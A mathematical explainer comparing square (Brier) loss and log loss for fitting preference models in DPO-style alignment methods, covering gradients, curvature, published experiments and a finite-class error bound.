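# Square loss and log loss for fitting preference models in policy optimisation: which gives the tighter bound, and when

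## Preference data, and policies used as predictors of preference

Preference optimisation trains a language model to write the kind of responses that people prefer when they compare two responses to the same prompt. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged the two stages into one. Its method, DPO, treats each candidate language model as a predictor of which response people will prefer, and keeps the candidate whose predictions best fit the comparisons.

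Which policy fits the preference data best depends on how one scores the fit. DPO uses log loss, the usual choice for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, replaced it with the squared error of the predicted probability and proved guarantees for labels that are private, corrupted or both. Square loss may or may not give a tighter bound, depending on if and how the labels were privatised or corrupted and on which part of the bound one compares.

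### The data and the Bradley-Terry model

A policy π is a language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability π(a | x) to each response a to a prompt x. The dataset holds n records (x, a, b, y), each with a prompt x, two responses a and b, and a binary label y. Both responses are independent samples from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The label y is 1 if the annotator preferred a and 0 if the annotator preferred b. The setting is offline, meaning that the learner cannot collect data beyond these n records.

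Nothing in a record shows how much better the preferred response was. To get from labels to rewards one needs a model of how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes an unknown reward r(x, a), with values between 0 and some Rmax, such that the probability q of preferring a to b is

q(x, a, b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid σ is the link function, which turns a reward difference into a probability. If Rmax is 1, no response can beat another more than about 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If Rmax is 5, the ceiling is above 99%. Labels are random even when none are corrupted. On a pair with q = 0.8, one label in five will, on average, favour the weaker response because of sampling noise.

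The model depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, and no number of labels can reveal the shift. The model also rules out cycles in which people on the whole prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Zhou and colleagues treat cyclic preferences separately, without a reward function.

The goal is to learn a policy whose responses have high true reward on average. Theorems express this as a gap, the average reward of a comparator policy minus that of the learned policy.

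### How a policy stands in for a reward

RLHF does not maximise reward alone. It subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the policy and π_ref, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The optimum of that objective has a closed form, and DPO follows from it in three lines. Write π_β for the optimal policy and Z(x) for the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one:

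π_β(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

r(x, a) = β log(π_β(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + β log Z(x)

q(x, a, b) = σ( β log(π_β(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) − β log(π_β(b | x)/π_ref(b | x)) )

Solving the first line for r gives the second. Substituting the second into the Bradley-Terry model gives the third, because the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. This cancellation makes the method practical, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and takes a lot of computation even to estimate.

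The right-hand side of the third line makes sense for any policy, not only the optimal one. Define the implicit reward of π as r_π(x, a) = β log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)), and its predicted preference as

p_π(x, a, b) = σ(r_π(x, a) − r_π(x, b)).

Every policy now predicts a preference probability for every pair of responses. The reference policy has an implicit reward of zero everywhere, so it predicts 0.5 for every pair. The change of variables loses little generality. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

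Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, changed one piece of this. Their concern was overoptimisation, in which the policy drifts towards responses that the data barely cover and that the fitted reward happens to overrate. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop it, and they add a χ² divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily. The resulting method, χPO, replaces log u in the implicit reward with

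φ(u) = u + log u, so that r_π(x, a) = β φ(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)).

The form of φ comes from a general rule. If the penalty is the average under π_ref of a convex function f of the ratio u, the optimal policy satisfies r = β f′(u) plus a constant for the prompt, provided f′ has no finite value at u = 0. The χ² divergence has f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 and f′(u) = u − 1, which is finite at zero, so its optimum can give some responses zero probability, in which case the identity fails. Adding the KL term u log u makes f′ unbounded at zero, and the derivative of the sum is u + log u.

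Suppose β = 0.1 and a policy leaves the probability of b at its reference value. To predict that a is preferred to b with probability 0.8, the policy needs an implicit reward difference of log 4 ≈ 1.39. Under DPO, it must then make a about a million times (4 to the tenth power) as likely as π_ref does. Under χPO, the extra u reduces this factor to about 12.3. More generally, the optimal policy's probability ratio to π_ref can grow like exp(Rmax/β) under the KL penalty but only like 1 + Rmax/β under the mixed penalty. This slower growth is why χPO's guarantee needs the data to cover only the comparator policy.

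### Why the prediction is clipped

Probability ratios can be very large or very close to zero, so a policy's implicit reward differences can lie far outside the range of any true reward difference. The analysis assumes some bound on them, Vmax, which may be much larger than Rmax. χPO and SquareχPO also clip the difference before applying the sigmoid:

p_π(x, a, b) = σ( clip(r_π(x, a) − r_π(x, b)) ),

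where clip replaces any value above 2Rmax with 2Rmax and any value below −2Rmax with −2Rmax. With Rmax = 1, every prediction then lies between 0.12 and 0.88.

True reward differences lie within ±Rmax, so clipping at ±2Rmax changes only incorrect predictors, and it keeps Vmax out of the statistical error of the fit. Clipping at ±Rmax would also leave the correct predictor unchanged, but the proof uses the wider window because a predicted difference that reaches ±2Rmax must be wrong by at least Rmax. Huang and colleagues use that margin to show that a policy with small average error can reach the clip on only a small fraction of pairs. Vmax reappears at the end of their argument because the final policy depends on the unclipped implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues describe the clip as a device for a slightly tighter bound, and the original form of DPO does not use it.

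### The class, realizability and the oracle

The learner chooses from a set of policies Π, in practice all the models that one architecture can produce with different weights. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) writes DPO as a minimisation over a user-specified Π. Each policy π defines one predictor p_π, so choosing a policy becomes a regression problem over the class of predictors {p_π : π in Π}. The theorems assume Π is finite and depend on its size only through log |Π|. For a log-linear policy with d parameters, a standard covering argument replaces log |Π| with roughly d.

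Policy realizability is the assumption that Π contains π_β, the optimum of the regularised objective, rather than the policy with the highest reward. By the third line of the derivation (or its χPO counterpart), p_π for π_β equals q on every pair, so the class contains the predictor that generated the clean labels. DPO and χPO have different regularised optima, so a class can be realizable for one and not for the other. Nobody can verify the assumption for a real network. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, note that when it fails, the same proof holds with an added term for the approximation error of the class.

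A second assumption is access to a regression oracle, a procedure that returns the member of the class with the smallest loss on the data. Gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to find this minimiser, so the theorems may not describe the checkpoint that a training run produces. However, Weng and colleagues prove bounds that hold for every member of the class at once (uniform convergence). These bounds still apply to a policy that falls short of the minimum, but they grow in proportion to its excess loss.

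### The two losses

For one record with label y, and writing p for p_π(x, a, b), the losses are

log loss: −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

square loss: (p − y)²

Forecasters know the second as the Brier score. It differs from the loss in IPO, another alignment method, which squares an error in the log-ratios without passing them through the sigmoid. For a pair on which the policy predicts p = 0.8, with natural logarithms:

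| Label | Log loss | Square loss |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 (a preferred) | 0.223 | 0.04 |
| y = 0 (b preferred) | 1.609 | 0.64 |

Neither loss is extreme at this level of confidence, but they differ sharply when the policy is nearly certain and the label disagrees. At p = 0.999 with y = 0, the log loss is 6.9 and the square loss is 0.998. Square loss cannot exceed 1, while log loss is unbounded, and Zhou and colleagues infer that corrupted labels may do more damage under log loss. The inference is reasonable for DPO, but clipping weakens it by limiting log loss to at most log(1 + e^(2Rmax)), which is about 2.1 for Rmax = 1 and about 10 for Rmax = 5.

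Expected square loss and expected log loss are both smallest when the predicted probability p equals the true probability q. The expected square loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the expected log loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions. With unlimited clean data and a realizable class, minimising either loss therefore gives the same predictor. Any difference comes from finite samples, bad labels or a class that doesn't contain the true distribution.

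Notation varies between papers. Many write each record as a preferred and a dispreferred response, so the log loss is −log p for the preferred one. Zhou and colleagues, and Weng and colleagues after them, recode the label as +1 or −1 and compare it with 2p − 1. On clean labels, this recoding multiplies the square loss by four and leaves the minimiser unchanged.

### From a loss to a guarantee

Proofs for the two losses follow the same steps. The first step shows that the policy with the smallest loss on n records predicts probabilities close to the true ones, on average over pairs drawn from π_ref. On clean data, the average squared error is of order log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof for square loss bounds the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, while the proof for log loss bounds the squared Hellinger distance, which compares their square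 roots.

The next step converts probability error into reward error, which introduces large constants because the sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero. Moving the reward difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, but moving it from 4 to 5 raises it by only 0.011, so a small error in probability can correspond to a large error in reward. The last step relates reward error to policy quality. The data show how accurate the implicit reward is on responses generated by π_ref, but the learned policy generates different ones, so its quality depends on how well the data cover the responses that matter.

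The choice of loss directly affects the first step, and can affect the second through the distance obtained in the first. The third step starts from a bound on reward error and is the same whichever loss produced that bound.

### Three meanings of "tighter"

All of these theorems give upper bounds on the gap to the comparator. A bound can be tighter in its rate in n, its dependence on Rmax or its dependence on label noise. A smaller bound for one loss does not by itself show that the loss produces better policies, since the other bound may be larger only because its proof is looser.

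Square loss does not improve the rate in n. With clean labels, Zhou and colleagues use it to recover the same 1/√n bound that χPO has with log loss.

The published theorems do not fully settle how the bounds depend on Rmax. Both theorems have a factor of e^(2Rmax), and Huang and colleagues regard such exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. But the Hellinger distance is more sensitive than the squared difference when probabilities are near 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. This could allow a sharper second step under log loss, so log loss can give the tighter bound on clean data.

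With label noise, which loss gives the tighter bound depends on whether the learner knows the noise rate. Randomised response protects annotators' privacy by flipping each label with a known probability, and it multiplies the statistical term of the bound by c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Zhou and colleagues proved this for square loss. Weng and colleagues, in work first posted in December 2025, removed this apparent advantage of square loss by obtaining the same factor for log loss when the predicted probabilities account for the known flipping. Under Huber corruption, an unknown fraction α of the labels comes from an arbitrary distribution. Weng and colleagues show that the bound for square loss then gains a term proportional to α, where the earlier analysis had √α; at 1% corruption that is 0.01 instead of 0.1, before constants. They don't prove a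 similar result for log loss and list the question as open.

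## Choosing the loss: what is squared, and how it behaves in training

Several alignment methods minimise a square loss, but they do not all square the same error. SquareχPO squares an error in probability, while IPO squares an error in the log-ratio. REBEL and SPPO fit log-ratios to rewards or estimated win probabilities instead of binary labels. A bound for one of these losses does not carry over to the others, and the losses behave differently in training.

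### Preference fitting as binary classification

Write h for the difference in log-ratio between two responses:

h = log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) − log(π(b | x)/π_ref(b | x)).

Under DPO the difference in implicit reward is z = βh. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat the label as one of two classes and z as the score of a classifier. If a is the preferred response, the loss on the record is f(z), and if b is preferred it is f(−z). Each choice of f gives an alignment method, and statisticians had already studied many candidates:

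| f(z) | Name in classification | Alignment method listed by Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^(−z)) | logistic loss | DPO |
| (z − 1)² | squared loss | IPO |
| max(0, 1 − z) | hinge loss | SLiC |
| e^(−z) | exponential loss | none |
| max(0, 1 − z)² | truncated quadratic loss | none |
| 1/(1 + e^z)² | Savage loss | none |

The last row is the Brier score under another name, because 1/(1 + e^z) equals 1 − σ(z). Zhou and colleagues describe SquareχPO as the first alignment method to use the Brier score, although they mention the Savage loss among earlier proposals. Tang and colleagues had already listed the formula for DPO's log-ratios. SquareχPO added the χPO form of the implicit reward, a rescaling for private labels, and the theorems. Tang and colleagues also present all six functions as convex, but the Savage loss is not convex.

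### What the other methods square

IPO compares h with a target that depends only on the label:

(h − 1/(2τ))² if y = 1, and (h + 1/(2τ))² if y = 0,

where τ is the regularisation strength. Papers scale this loss in different ways. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) has (βh − 1/2)², which has the same minimiser with β in place of τ. Tang and colleagues use (βh − 1)², so their β is 2τ. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, write (h − τ)², where a larger τ means weaker regularisation.

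REBEL works in rounds. In each round the developer samples pairs of responses, scores them with a reward function r, and fits the next policy by minimising

[ (1/η)( log(π(a | x)/π_t(a | x)) − log(π(b | x)/π_t(b | x)) ) − (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) ]²,

where π_t is the current policy and η a step size. The target is a real number, the observed difference in reward. Zhou and colleagues use a similar regression in their algorithm for cyclic preferences. They first estimate a preference function from the labels, then compute rewards from that function and regress on the reward differences. Label noise therefore affects only the estimation step.

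SPPO also works in rounds, but it fits one response at a time. It minimises

[ log(π(a | x)/π_t(a | x)) − η( P(a beats π_t) − 1/2 ) ]²,

where P(a beats π_t) is an estimate of how often a wins against a response from the current policy. The 1/2 stands in for a normalising constant that would be expensive to compute.

### What each loss recovers with unlimited data

Log loss and the Brier score are both minimised in expectation when σ(z) = q, so both recover the log-odds, z = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the true reward difference.

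For IPO the calculation takes one line. On a pair that annotators label 1 with probability q, the expected loss is

q(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − q)(h + 1/(2τ))² = h² − h(2q − 1)/τ + 1/(4τ²),

and its minimum is at h = (2q − 1)/(2τ). This is linear in the preference probability and never exceeds 1/(2τ). With β = τ = 0.1, the targets are:

| q | Log-odds | h under log loss or Brier score | h under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
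| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 5.0 |

Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the log-odds but raises IPO's target by less than a quarter. The last row, q = 1, matters even though the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards never produces it, because most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, so their observed frequency is 0 or 1. A policy flexible enough to fit every record separately can always lower its log loss by increasing z. Tang and colleagues point out that IPO was designed with this failure of DPO in mind.

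The Brier score also keeps falling as z grows, so it slows the growth of z but does not stop it. For large z, its gradient shrinks like 2e^(−2z), and that of log loss like e^(−z). Over t small steps of gradient descent on a single record, z grows roughly like log t with log loss and like half of log t with the Brier score. *Generalized Preference Optimization* groups the Savage and logistic losses together because the log-ratio keeps rising under both as the gradient vanishes, while under the squared and hinge losses it stops or comes back down.

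With more than two responses, a policy may be unable to meet all of IPO's targets at once. The log-ratio difference between responses c and a must equal the difference between c and b plus the difference between b and a. Log-odds under the Bradley-Terry model add up in the same way, but preference probabilities do not. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 2 and 4. IPO's target, (2q − 1)/(2τ), is 0.762/(2τ) for each neighbouring pair and 0.964/(2τ) for the outer pair, although the two neighbouring targets sum to 1.523/(2τ). No policy can meet all three. If the reference policy samples the three responses equally often, the least-squares compromise is 0.575/(2τ) for each neighbouring pair and 1.150/(2τ) for the outer pair.

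Tang and colleagues note that the compromise reached by the squared loss is, up to a constant, the average probability that a response beats the others in the data. In the notation above, the log-ratio of a tends to P(a beats π_ref)/τ plus a constant for the prompt. The policy with these log-ratios maximises its win rate against π_ref minus τ times the KL divergence. SPPO has the same limit, with π_t in place of π_ref and η in place of 1/τ. Given exact rewards and a rich enough class, REBEL recovers the reward differences multiplied by η.

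Under the Bradley-Terry model, IPO still ranks responses correctly, because a response with a higher reward has a higher average win probability. But it compresses the differences, and it estimates win rates, whereas log loss and the Brier score estimate rewards. A theorem on how quickly IPO approaches its own target therefore cannot be compared with a theorem on reward error. Only log loss and the Brier score, applied to the same class of predictors, give comparable bounds on the same error.

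### Gradients on confident mistakes

Log loss and the Brier score have the same minimiser but different gradients. With respect to z, they are

log loss: σ(z) − y

Brier score: 2(σ(z) − y) σ′(z), where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

The extra factor 2σ′(z) is at most 1/2 and goes to zero when the policy is confident in either direction. The table gives gradients for a record with label 1 and includes the squared loss (z − 1)² for comparison. A negative gradient means training raises z.

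| z | σ(z) | Log loss | Brier score | (z − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | −0.998 | −0.005 | −14 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −0.881 | −0.185 | −6 |
| −0.69 | 0.333 | −0.667 | −0.296 | −3.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.119 | −0.025 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | −0.00001 | 10 |

At z = −6 the policy gives b a probability of winning close to 1, but the label favours a. Of the two square losses, the squared log-ratio has a much larger gradient here than log loss, while the Brier score has almost none, about 200 times less than log loss.

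Whether a small gradient is desirable depends on whether the label or the policy is wrong. Suppose the policy correctly predicts that a wins about once in 404 comparisons, and 1% of labels are flipped at random. About four in five of the records with label 1 on such pairs are then flips, and a small gradient limits their effect on the policy. Tang and colleagues mention that the Savage loss has proved robust to outliers in classification. If the policy's prediction is wrong, though, those same records carry the information needed to correct it, and the Brier score's small gradient makes the correction slow. With a small fixed step size on a single record, bringing z from −6 to 0 takes about 30 times as many steps under the Brier score as under log loss.

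Zhou and colleagues describe the advantage of square loss differently, writing that it "avoids extreme gradient values for small probability estimates". This is true of gradients with respect to the predicted probability p. For label 1, the gradient is −1/p for log loss and 2(p − 1) for the Brier score, or about −404 and −2 at z = −6. But training changes p only through z, and the chain rule multiplies both gradients by σ′(z) = p(1 − p). This cancels the 1/p in the log loss gradient, leaving −(1 − p), which cannot exceed 1 in size. So the log loss gradient in z cannot explode, and the Brier score instead changes how much a confident mistake counts.

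Clipping reduces the difference between the two losses, because the gradient is exactly zero under either loss when z is beyond ±2Rmax. With Rmax = 1, the unclipped range is −2 to 2, so a record at z = −6 has no direct effect on the policy under either loss. Within that range, the Brier gradient is at least about a fifth of the log-loss gradient. With Rmax = 5, the range is −10 to 10, so the figures for z = −6 in the table apply in full.

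### The start of training, and non-convexity

Training normally starts from π_ref, where z = 0 on every pair. Around that point the two losses are nearly the same function. To second order, for label 1,

log loss ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8

Brier score ≈ 1/4 − z/4 + z²/16.

Near z = 0, the Brier score is approximately half the log loss plus a constant, so doubling its learning rate makes the first steps of plain gradient descent almost identical to those under log loss. Tang and colleagues show more generally that every smooth loss in their family acts near z = 0 like IPO's squared loss, with a regularisation strength of β|f″(0)/f′(0)|. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| is 1/2 for both log loss and the Brier score and 1 for (z − 1)². The losses diverge only once training has moved the policy some distance from the reference.

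Curvature is what separates them further out. Log loss is convex in z. The second derivative of the Brier score for label 1 is

2σ(z)(1 − σ(z))²(3σ(z) − 1),

which is negative when σ(z) is below 1/3, or z below about −0.69. To the left of that point the loss flattens towards 1.

This does no lasting harm on a single pair, because the expected Brier score still has only one stationary point, at σ(z) = q. It can cause trouble when records share parameters. For example, a policy might have one parameter θ and three records with label 1, on which z equals 10θ, −θ and −θ. The total Brier score has a minimum of about 0.61 near θ = 0.15, but if training starts below roughly θ = −0.4, gradient descent drives θ towards minus infinity, where the total approaches 1. Log loss on the same records has a single minimum. Training that starts at θ = 0, which corresponds to π_ref, reaches the better solution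 under both losses.

The difference matters most for log-linear policies under DPO's parameterisation, where z is linear in the parameters up to a constant. Log loss is then convex in the parameters, but the Brier score is not. With a neural network, neither is convex. Clipping also makes log loss non-convex, because the clipped loss is flat at its highest value and then falls. Assuming access to a regression oracle is therefore a stronger assumption for the Brier score than for unclipped log loss.

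### What loss curvature implies for the learned policy

Agarwal and colleagues provide the most direct theoretical argument for a square loss on clean preference data, but the loss they have in mind is IPO's. They study a general offline method with loss ℓ and compare the learned policy π with a benchmark π*, the policy whose log-ratio differences minimise the expected loss on every pair. Their bound is

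E[KL(π* ‖ π)] ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)(Cε/c).

Here ε is the excess expected loss of π over π*, C measures how well the data cover the responses of π*, and R bounds the size of h. The constant c is the curvature, meaning that an error of e in h must raise the expected loss by at least (c/2)e². The proof uses curvature to show that the average squared error in h is at most 2ε/c. It then uses coverage to bound the error on responses that π* generates, and converts this into a bound on a KL divergence.

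For the squared loss, c is a constant that doesn't depend on R, though the paper gives its value as 1/2 or 1 in the text and 2 in a table. For log loss, c shrinks exponentially as R grows, because the loss flattens out when the policy is confident. The paper concludes that the squared loss is ideal as far as this bound is concerned.

That conclusion depends on the benchmark π*, which changes with the loss. For log loss on Bradley-Terry data with π_ref as the base policy, π* is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. For the squared loss, π* must satisfy h = 2q − 1 on every pair (taking τ = 1/2), which no policy can do in the example with rewards 0, 2 and 4, or whenever three responses to a prompt have three different Bradley-Terry rewards. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is the assumption most likely to fail for the squared loss. It holds if q = 1/2 + (r(a) − r(b))/2,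 a model they consider less realistic than Bradley-Terry. In the conference version, they extend the theorem to approximate realizability by replacing ε with ε plus twice the misfit, an added term that more data does not reduce.

The excess losses are not comparable either, because an excess of 0.01 in log loss is a different amount of error from an excess of 0.01 in squared loss. The theorem takes the excess loss ε as given. The paper suggests that ε is typically of order √(log |Π|/n) for a finite class, which would make the leading terms of the bound shrink only like n^(−1/4).

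The curvature argument favours the log loss over the Brier score. At the correct prediction, the expected log loss has curvature σ′(z) and the expected Brier score has curvature 2σ′(z)², which is always smaller. At q = 0.99 the values are about 0.0099 and 0.0002. IPO's squared loss has constant curvature only because it omits the sigmoid, which SquareχPO restores. Lower curvature alone does not determine which bound is tighter, because the Brier score's excess loss may also be smaller, but Agarwal and colleagues' argument for the squared loss does not support SquareχPO on clean data.

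### Experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested log loss against squared loss on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that human judges had compared. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 32, adding a small KL penalty towards the reference policy. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each loss. They then prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the trained model's summaries with those of the initial policy, and to prefer very short summaries of high quality.

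Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. Quality peaked at about 2,000 steps with both, then collapsed with log loss but stayed roughly stable with the squared loss. The probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell during training under either loss, but much more steeply under log loss. With π_ref as the base policy, the average h at the end was about 73 for log loss and 4.7 for the squared loss. The reported curvatures at these values are 0.00066 for log loss and 2.0 for the squared loss.

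Those curvatures are measured in the scaled quantity βh, but the theorem uses curvature in h itself. The best β for log loss was 0.1 and the reported squared-loss runs used 0.5, so the curvatures in h are about 0.0000066 for log loss and 0.5 for squared loss. They differ by an even larger factor than the published figures do. With the squared loss, using π_ref instead of a uniform base policy also gave consistently better results.

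The experiment is good evidence that DPO's log-ratios can grow uncontrollably in long training and that IPO's bounded target limits that growth. It is weaker evidence that the squared loss learns a better policy, because stopping at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse. The best β for log loss was also the smallest value in the grid, so the search may have missed a better one. Tang and colleagues, who also ran a summarisation task, found similar performance across losses once they tuned β for each. They found the same in a controlled setting where they tracked how performance rises and then falls as the policy moves away from π_ref.

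None of this tests the Brier score against log loss with everything else held fixed. Zhou and colleagues ran one small comparison of that kind, though only with noisy labels. They used GPT-4o to generate 1,697 preference pairs about financial decisions, in which the lower-risk option was always preferred, and trained GPT2-large with χPO and with SquareχPO. They applied randomised response to the labels at ε = 0.5, which flips about 38% of them, and also corrupted the labels at a rate of 10%. They then used Llama3-70b to compare each trained model's outputs with those of the supervised model. When corruption came before randomised response, SquareχPO beat the supervised model in 67.0% of comparisons and χPO did so in 64.2%. When the order was reversed, the figures were 60.0% and 59.8%.

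These are averages over five random seeds, but the test set held only about 170 prompts. With that many prompts, a single win rate near 65% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so a gap of 2.8 points could easily be chance.

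## Proving the square-loss bound over a finite policy class

On clean data, the least-squares policy has squared error of at most order log(|Π|/δ)/n. The argument for this bound predates preference optimisation. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used a version of it for reinforcement learning, and Zhou and colleagues extended it to private and corrupted labels.

The algebra is simplest with the labels y recoded as +1 and −1. Write v for the prompt and the two responses together, and h(v) = 2p(v) − 1 for a policy's prediction. Then h is the policy's estimate of the average label on v, and the true average is h* = 2q − 1. Both lie between −1 and 1, and an error in h is twice the corresponding error in p. By realizability, some policy in Π has h* as its predictor. The quantity to bound is

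M(h) = E[(h(v) − h*(v))²],

where the average is over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from π_ref.

### The excess loss of one predictor

Nobody knows h*, so nobody can compute M(h) directly. The proof gets at it through the excess loss, which is how much worse h does than h* on a single record:

U = (h − y)² − (h* − y)² = (h − h*)(h + h* − 2y).

Given v, the label averages h*, so the second factor averages h − h* and

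E[U | v] = (h − h*)².

The expected excess loss therefore equals M(h). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes this as the point where prediction and estimation become the same goal. A predictor with nearly the lowest possible expected loss must be close to h*.

The proof also needs to know how much U varies. Since h, h* and y all lie between −1 and 1, the factor h + h* − 2y is at most 4 in size, and so

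E[U²] ≤ 16 M(h).

Freedman's inequality turns these two facts into a statement about the data. Suppose D_1, …, D_n each have mean zero given what came before, and none exceeds R. Then for any λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1/R, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

ΣD_i ≤ (e − 2) λ ΣE[D_i²] + log(1/δ′)/λ.

Take D_i = M(h) − U_i. No U_i is below −4 and M(h) is at most 4, so R = 8 works. The variance of D_i is at most E[U²], hence at most 16M(h). Choosing λ = 1/23 makes the first term on the right slightly less than nM(h)/2, which gives

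nM(h) − ΣU_i ≤ nM(h)/2 + 23 log(1/δ′).

Half of nM(h) now moves to the left side. After dividing by n/2,

M(h) ≤ (2/n) ΣU_i + 46 log(1/δ′)/n.

### From one predictor to the whole class

This inequality holds for a predictor fixed before anyone looks at the data. The least-squares predictor ĥ is not fixed in advance, because the learner picks it using the same records, and the choice favours predictors that happened to be lucky on them. The union bound deals with this by making the inequality hold for every predictor in the class. If each one fails with probability at most δ/|Π|, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in the class,

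M(h) ≤ (2/n) ΣU_i + 46 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Now apply it to ĥ. Its total loss is no larger than that of any other member of the class, including h*, so its total excess loss ΣU_i is at most zero. That leaves

M(ĥ) ≤ 46 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Realizability enters only in this last step, where h* has to be one of the candidates that ĥ beat.

The constant 46 is loose. Given v, the exact mean of (h + h* − 2y)² is (h − h*)² + 4(1 − h*²), which is at most 16/3. Repeating the argument with 16/3 in place of 16, and with λ = 1/8, reduces the constant to 16.

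The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Going from a million policies to a trillion raises log(|Π|/δ) from 16.8 to 30.6 at δ = 0.05, so the bound less than doubles. If training stops early, with an average square loss 0.001 above the minimum, the bound on M grows by at most 0.002. With 10,000 records and a million policies, log(|Π|/δ)/n is 0.0017, so this optimisation error is comparable to the statistical error.

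### Why the rate is 1/n and not 1/√n

Suppose every pair is a toss-up, so h* = 0, and a wrong predictor outputs 0.1 on every pair. Its excess loss on each record is 0.01 − 0.2y, with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.2. Over 10,000 records the total has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, so the wrong predictor looks better than h* only if the total falls more than five standard deviations below its mean. For a predictor that outputs 0.04, the total has mean 16 and standard deviation 8, so the threshold is only two standard deviations. Making the error 2.5 times smaller divides the mean by 6.25, but it also divides the standard deviation by 2.5.

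In general the total excess loss has mean nM and standard deviation at most 4√(nM). The mean is therefore at least √(nM)/4 standard deviations above zero, so we can rule out a predictor once M is a large enough multiple of 1/n. If the noise did not shrink as h approached h*, the standard deviation would stay of order √n, and we could rule out only predictors with M well above 1/√n.

Hoeffding's inequality gives this weaker result because it uses only the range of U, which is −4 to 4 however close h is to h*. With the same union bound it yields

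M(ĥ) ≤ √(32 log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Take |Π| = 10⁶, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, so that log(|Π|/δ) ≈ 16.8. The bounds on the root-mean-square error in h are:

| Rate for M | Constants set to one | Constants from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| log(\|Π\|/δ)/n (Freedman) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| √(log(\|Π\|/δ)/n) (Hoeffding) | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The corresponding errors in p are half as large. With constants set to one, reaching 0.04 would take about six million records at the slow rate and 10,000 at the fast rate.

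In the toss-up example, a million wrong predictors could each predict +e or −e on every pair, in unrelated random patterns. With e = 0.04, about 23,000 of them would have a lower total loss than h* by luck. The chance that even one does so falls to 5% when e reaches about 0.11. So 0.04 is too optimistic as a guarantee, and the proof's 0.16 is not far off.

The gap between the final policy and the comparator scales with the root-mean-square error, so the fast rate gives a gap of order 1/√n and the slow rate gives one of order n^(−1/4), as in Agarwal and colleagues' theorem. Foster and Rakhlin note that the slow rate is the best possible for bounded losses in general. The fast rate depends on the curvature of the square loss.

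Statisticians call the underlying property a Bernstein condition, and logistic loss has it too. *Estimation bounds and sharp oracle inequalities of regularized procedures* (2017) gives the condition for logistic loss with constant 4e^(2b), where b bounds the classifier's score. With scores clipped at 2Rmax, the constant is 4e^(4Rmax). It is not directly comparable with the square-loss constant of 16, because the two refer to different errors. The logistic condition measures squared error in the score, and therefore in the reward difference. The square-loss proof has so far bounded only the error in probability, and converting that into an error in reward introduces its own exponential factor.

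### What the proof uses

The proof needs bounded labels and predictions, a predictor in the class that equals the conditional mean of the labels, and records drawn independently from one distribution. It uses nothing else from the Bradley-Terry model. Rmax and Vmax do not appear, because the sigmoid keeps every prediction between 0 and 1 even without clipping.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives nearly the same proof for predictions of the total reward of a trajectory. Its error bound is of order Vmax² log(|R|/δ)/n, where R is the class of reward functions and Vmax bounds the total reward. Fitting probabilities instead of rewards avoids the factor of Vmax² at this stage.

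The number of possible prompts and responses does not affect the bound either, because the bound depends on how many predictors the learner chooses between. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and almost none of them will appear in the data. The bound applies only to the average error over pairs drawn from π_ref.

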